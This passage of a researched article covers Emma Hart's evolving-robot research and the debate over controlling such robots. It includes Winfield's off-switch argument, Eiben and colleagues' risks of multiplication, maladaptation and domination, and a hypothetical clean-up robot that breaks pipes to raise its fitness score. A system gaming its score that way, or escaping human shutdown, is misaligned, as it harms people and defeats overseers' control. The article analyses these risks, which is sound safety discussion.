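The nursery seems to have made less progress. In 2021, Eiben knew of no working training facility for newborn robots, but expected one to be working together with a fabricator and a test ground within five to ten years (2026 to 2031). *From real-time adaptation to social learning in robot ecosystems*, a later paper about the same approach, rated learning as the least developed of the three stages of a robot's life.

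Angus and colleagues described their paper as "not a presentation of a successful system for others to replicate". Some of the problems came from the project's ambition. The team chose a weaker type of battery because it hoped that robots would one day recharge themselves unattended, and this limited which robots it could build. The project showed that a machine can build evolved robots, but there is no good evidence that the team evolved a physical colony over many generations.

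### Robot design in 2025 and 2026

Matching controllers to new bodies is still a problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, surveyed more than a hundred recent studies and noted that even a minor change to a body can make a learned controller useless. Researchers are still looking for better ways to reuse what earlier robots have learned, and two 2026 papers, *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots* and *Integrating Sample Inheritance into Bayesian Optimization for Evolutionary Robotics*, cite the ARE archive as an earlier approach.

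The biggest change is that language models can now design robots. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents a stock of standard parts, motors and one custom part that they could 3D print. The agents had to design and program robots to cross ten obstacles, including a wall, a gap and a rope, at three levels of difficulty. In simulation, they solved 98% of the tasks at the easiest level, 70% at the second and 48% at the hardest.

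Nehme and colleagues also built 135 of the robots by hand, which makes their study one of the best recent tests of the reality gap. None of the first 15 designs that passed in simulation could cross the real course. An agent then corrected the simulator using measurements and videos of real runs, after which 66% of the designs that succeeded in simulation also worked in reality. At the two easier levels the figure was 73%, rising to 93% after the agents watched videos of their failures and redesigned the robots. ARE had also planned to use physical tests to correct its simulator.

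A genetic algorithm with the same budget of 30 simulations per task solved nothing, and conventional search with ten times as many solved at most 20% of the easiest tasks. This is strong evidence that agents need far fewer attempts, probably because they already know a lot of engineering. It is weaker evidence of what evolution can do with a realistic budget, because Le Goff and colleagues allowed about 200 trials just to train the controller of a single body.

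Language models still need a way to check their designs. Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026), in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, asked GPT-5.5 to choose components directly for a small quadcopter and a line-following robot. They couldn't verify any of the 30 designs as feasible. They had more success when the model wrote the engineering rules, a person corrected them, and a conventional optimiser chose the parts. The *RoboBuilder* agents also passed almost nothing when they had only one attempt at a design and no simulator.

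Some recent systems combine the two approaches, with a language model proposing changes to a robot's body and an evolutionary algorithm keeping the better ones, much as FunSearch does with programs. In the abstract of her 2026 talk, Hart presents evolutionary computation and language models as complementary tools for automating robot design, and promises examples from her group's recent work.

Her own research has continued in two related areas, faster testing and robots that keep learning from their own experience and that of other robots. The learning research is close to her earlier work on optimisers. On testing, Edinburgh Napier University lists a 2024 paper by Arza, Le Goff and Hart about stopping evaluations early, which would be particularly useful for physical robots because every trial takes real time.

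## Public statements on evolving robots and AI policy

If a machine can design, build and breed robots with little human help, people need a way to control what it makes. Hart's public articles and talks mostly explain why such a machine would be useful. In a February 2021 article, she argued for taking people out of the process and wrote almost nothing about how they would control the results. Two of her ARE colleagues, Winfield and Eiben, have discussed control in more detail, and both favour a design that people can shut down.

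### Removing the human from the loop

The Conversation published the article under the title *We're teaching robots to evolve autonomously*. Hart's main example was an advance party of robots that would prepare another planet for human settlers. Her argument has five steps:

1. Engineers don't know what a robot would need in such a place, including how it would survive the pressure, temperature and corrosion.
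2. Evolution has solved this kind of problem in nature, and a computer can run its own version in hours or minutes. Engineers have already used it to design gas nozzles and satellite antennas.
3. Evolving physical robots that move still takes a lot of human supervision.
4. The robots would work far from Earth, where people couldn't supervise them in this way.
5. The system therefore has to design, build and test its robots by itself. In Hart's words, "we'll need to remove the human from the loop".

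The first three steps of the argument are convincing, but the conclusion depends on what "the loop" means. A person can be in the loop by doing or approving every step of the process, or by watching it with the power to stop it. Hart gives good reasons for removing the first kind of involvement, but not all of them apply to the second.

Human oversight becomes less practical with distance. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could steer a robot there in real time, but a team could still review each day's designs and cancel the bad ones. Hart also mentions exoplanets, which orbit other stars. The nearest is more than four light years away, so a command to stop would take over four years to arrive. She is right that human oversight is impractical at that distance, and any safeguards would have to be in place before launch.

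The first major use Hart planned for the robots was clearing old waste from a nuclear reactor. She wanted to use robots there because the work is dangerous for people and expensive. Neither the danger nor the expense is a reason to give up oversight, because operators could watch from a safe distance and switch the system off.

Hart's long-term vision was ecosystems of robots that work for long periods "without the need for direct human oversight". The word "direct" leaves room for people to set limits in advance or check on the robots occasionally, but she doesn't say whether she meant this. She also doesn't discuss who could stop the process, how many robots it could make, or what should happen to a robot that does its task well but causes damage. She describes removing and recycling the less successful robots, but she defines success as performance on the task.

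The article was short and written for general readers, so the omission doesn't show that Hart opposed safeguards. ARE's design also gave people an obvious place to add them, because every new robot had to come out of RoboFab.

### Talks and later coverage

Hart recorded a TED talk on the same subject at TEDWomen in Palm Springs, California, in December 2021. TED put it online in April 2022 and released a podcast version, *Self-assembling robots and the potential of artificial evolution* (2022), on 29 April. Edinburgh Napier University's summary of the talk is close to the argument in her article.

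The talk had more than 1.8 million views by May 2025, when Robot Talk (2025) interviewed Hart. The published descriptions of the talk and the interview don't mention safety or human control, but they are only a few sentences long, so she may have discussed these topics.

The University of York lists a 2022 New Scientist article, *Meet the robots that can reproduce, learn and evolve all by themselves*. The short introduction under its headline includes the question of whether such robots could pose a danger. Editors usually write these introductions, so the question isn't evidence of Hart's view.

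In the abstract of her 2026 talk, Hart wrote that advances in AI, materials, 3D printing and assembly were making it possible to fully automate the design and manufacture of robots. She said she would "touch on some ethical issues" near the end of the talk, but the abstract does not include the issues or her conclusions about them.

### Could the robots multiply out of control?

Winfield answered this question in Digital Trends' *Evolving, self-replicating robots are here* (2021), published two months after Hart's article. He gave two reasons for thinking that a system like ARE's could not get out of control.

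One constraint is the colony's limited stock of parts. Winfield imagined landing several RoboFabs on a planet, each of which would make robots and test them on the spot. The RoboFabs couldn't make motors, sensors or electronics. If a RoboFab arrived with 200 motors, it could never have more than 100 two-wheeled robots running at once. Parts would also wear out, including those of the RoboFabs, so the whole colony would eventually stop. The recycling that Hart described would only make the stock last longer.

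Winfield's other reason is that the robots pass on their genomes but only the fabricator can build their children, so people can stop reproduction by switching it off. He contrasted this with von Neumann replicators, machines that copy themselves and whose copies do the same, which the mathematician John von Neumann proposed in the late 1940s. Winfield thought that creating such machines by accident would be "a very bad idea".

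At four hours per robot, one fabricator makes six robots a day, or 42 in a week. If instead one robot could copy itself every four hours, and every copy did the same, there would be 64 robots after a day and more than four trillion after a week, assuming materials never ran out.

Winfield's argument is strong for the system ARE was building, but as Digital Trends pointed out, it would fail if robots learned to mine materials and make their own motors and electronics. It also depends on who builds the system. The team planned to publish its designs so others could build their own versions, and nothing would require those builders to keep reproduction in one place.

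Hart and Winfield were describing the same project and may not disagree, since a system can run without a person involved in its daily operation and still have an off switch. But Winfield explained why he wanted the switch, while Hart described RoboFab in her article only as a way to automate manufacturing.

### Harm without runaway growth

A small number of robots could still do damage. Eiben examined this with an ecologist and two philosophers in a paper published in November 2021. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, in *Robot Evolution*, described three risks:

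- **Multiplication:** too many robots use up space, energy or raw materials, as a plague of locusts strips a field.
- **Maladaptation:** robots evolve behaviour that helps with their task but harms people. They might cut up car tyres to get rubber, for example.
- **Domination:** robots become so capable and reliable that they start arranging people's lives, much as a parent does for a child. Nobody need be hurt, but people would lose some of their independence.

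Winfield's limits deal mainly with multiplication. Maladaptation is probably the most realistic of the three for a project like ARE, because it can happen without large numbers of robots or much intelligence. Suppose a clean-up robot's fitness is the amount of waste it moves in an hour. A robot that breaks through a pipe to take a shortcut will move more waste than one that goes around. Unless the score penalises broken pipes, selection will favour the first robot, and its offspring will inherit the behaviour.

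Eiben and colleagues traced these problems to what they call second-order engineering. Engineers normally design a robot, but here they design a process that designs the robot, which gives them less influence over the result. Evolution also produces many failures and occasional large surprises, which raises the chance of a harmful result. They argued that robots with the intelligence of an animal could do serious harm, especially in groups, and contrasted this with superintelligence, which many people in 2021 considered implausible or remote.

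Their main remedy, like Winfield's, was a central place for making robots, but they gave it more jobs than he did. It could count the robots, limit how many it made each day, test each one for safety before release, and stop reproduction altogether. They also suggested using simulations to predict where evolution was heading, and giving robots values that would make them less likely to set dangerous goals. They admitted that accurate prediction was out of reach, and warned that evolution could gradually weaken any of these controls, so people would have to keep checking and updating them.

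The most important thing missing from Hart's account is safety testing before release. Such tests would catch the robot that breaks pipes if the test course had pipes in it, but not if the damage only appeared somewhere unlike the test site. The ARE robot that relied on gaps in the floor to drive straight shows how easily a robot's behavior can depend on its surroundings.

Fumiya Iida, a Cambridge engineer who had also built evolving robots, was more confident. In *How we built a robot that can evolve*, a 2015 article that Hart's article links to, he wrote that such robots would always stay "within our expected boundaries and control". He reasoned that engineers build technology piece by piece and understand how each piece works.

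That argument is a poor fit for evolution, which can find designs that work for reasons nobody understands. Digital Trends gives the example of an evolved satellite component that looked like a bent paper clip and outperformed every human design, though engineers couldn't explain it. People can still control something they don't understand, but a robot, unlike a satellite component, can move around and cause damage, so Iida needed more support for "always" than he gave.

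### Who would be responsible?

If a robot that nobody designed causes an accident, it may be hard to decide who is to blame. Eiben and colleagues turned to a theory by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which sets two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must behave in line with human interests, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands both how it works and why that matters morally.

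Eiben and colleagues thought that central production and monitoring would do much to meet the first condition. The second was harder, because nobody yet understood well enough how evolution would unfold over many generations. Good records would help, and a computer can store every robot's family tree. People can also inspect a new genome and reject it before the robot exists.

Assigning responsibility is a more serious problem for Hart's proposal than for ordinary automation. If people no longer oversee the process at all, the best candidates for responsibility are those who chose the fitness score and switched the system on. They might reasonably answer for a missing penalty in the first generation, but it is less clear that they should answer for a behaviour that appears 50 generations later on another planet.

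Eiben and colleagues also considered whether people might owe something to the robots. Machines that reproduce and evolve share some features with living things, so some people might see shutting down the whole population as killing and hesitate to do it. Hart's article ends with language that could encourage this view, describing robots that are "conceived and born" and can change over time "just like us". She probably meant this figuratively, and the concern is remote for ARE's robots, which were simple machines doing simple tasks.

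Estimates vary on when these questions will become urgent. Eiben and colleagues expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve at least partly by themselves within a decade, by about 2031. Matt Hale, who was building RoboFab, told Digital Trends that a fully autonomous system doing a real job was several decades away. Both estimates could be right, since Hale was describing a much harder milestone.

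### Scotland's AI strategy

Hart sat on the steering committee for Scotland's first national AI strategy, which the Scottish Government published in March 2021 (Davidson, 2021, *Trust and ethics placed at heart of Scotland's artificial intelligence strategy*). The strategy launched about six months late.

Hart and Helen Hastie of Heriot-Watt University represented SICSA, the alliance of computer science departments. Kate Forbes, a government minister, chaired the committee, whose other members came from business, trade unions, charities, local government and the arts. Edinburgh Napier University dates Hart's appointment to 2020, but the Data Lab (2019), the innovation centre that coordinated the work, announced in October 2019 that the committee was already in place, with a seat for SICSA. Hart may have taken up the seat a few months later.

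She also joined an eleven-member working group on developing AI services and products, alongside people from Barclays, McKinsey and several universities. The Scottish Government doesn't list her as a member of the separate group on ethics and regulation. Dozens of people contributed to the strategy, and the government also consulted the public, so none of the text can safely be treated as Hart's own view.

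The Scottish Government's *Artificial intelligence strategy* set the goal of making Scotland a leader in "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive AI". It adopted five principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries:

- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- It should respect the law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as human intervention where necessary.
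- People should be able to understand and challenge its results.
- It should be secure and safe throughout its life, with continual checks for risk.
- The people and organisations that develop or run it should be accountable for it.

The Scottish Government also adopted UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, and planned a Scottish AI Alliance to lead the work. These principles and plans created no new legal duties for developers. The government has since issued a successor, *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031*, but it's unclear whether Hart was involved.

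The 2021 principles appeared a month after Hart called for removing the human from the loop. Her proposal is compatible with them if people can still intervene when something goes wrong, which her article doesn't mention. Continual safety checks would be unusually demanding for evolving robots, because tests of one generation don't cover the next.

When the Royal Society of Edinburgh elected her a Fellow in March 2022, Hart said she wanted to raise awareness of how AI could help secure Scotland's future "in a way that is trustworthy, ethical and inclusive", repeating the strategy's three adjectives. This suggests that she supports the strategy's aims, but she did not say what they would require in practice.

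Hart doesn't take a position on the wider risks of AI or on how governments should regulate it in this remark or in her Conversation article, and the published descriptions of her talks don't mention one. She may have discussed these subjects elsewhere.
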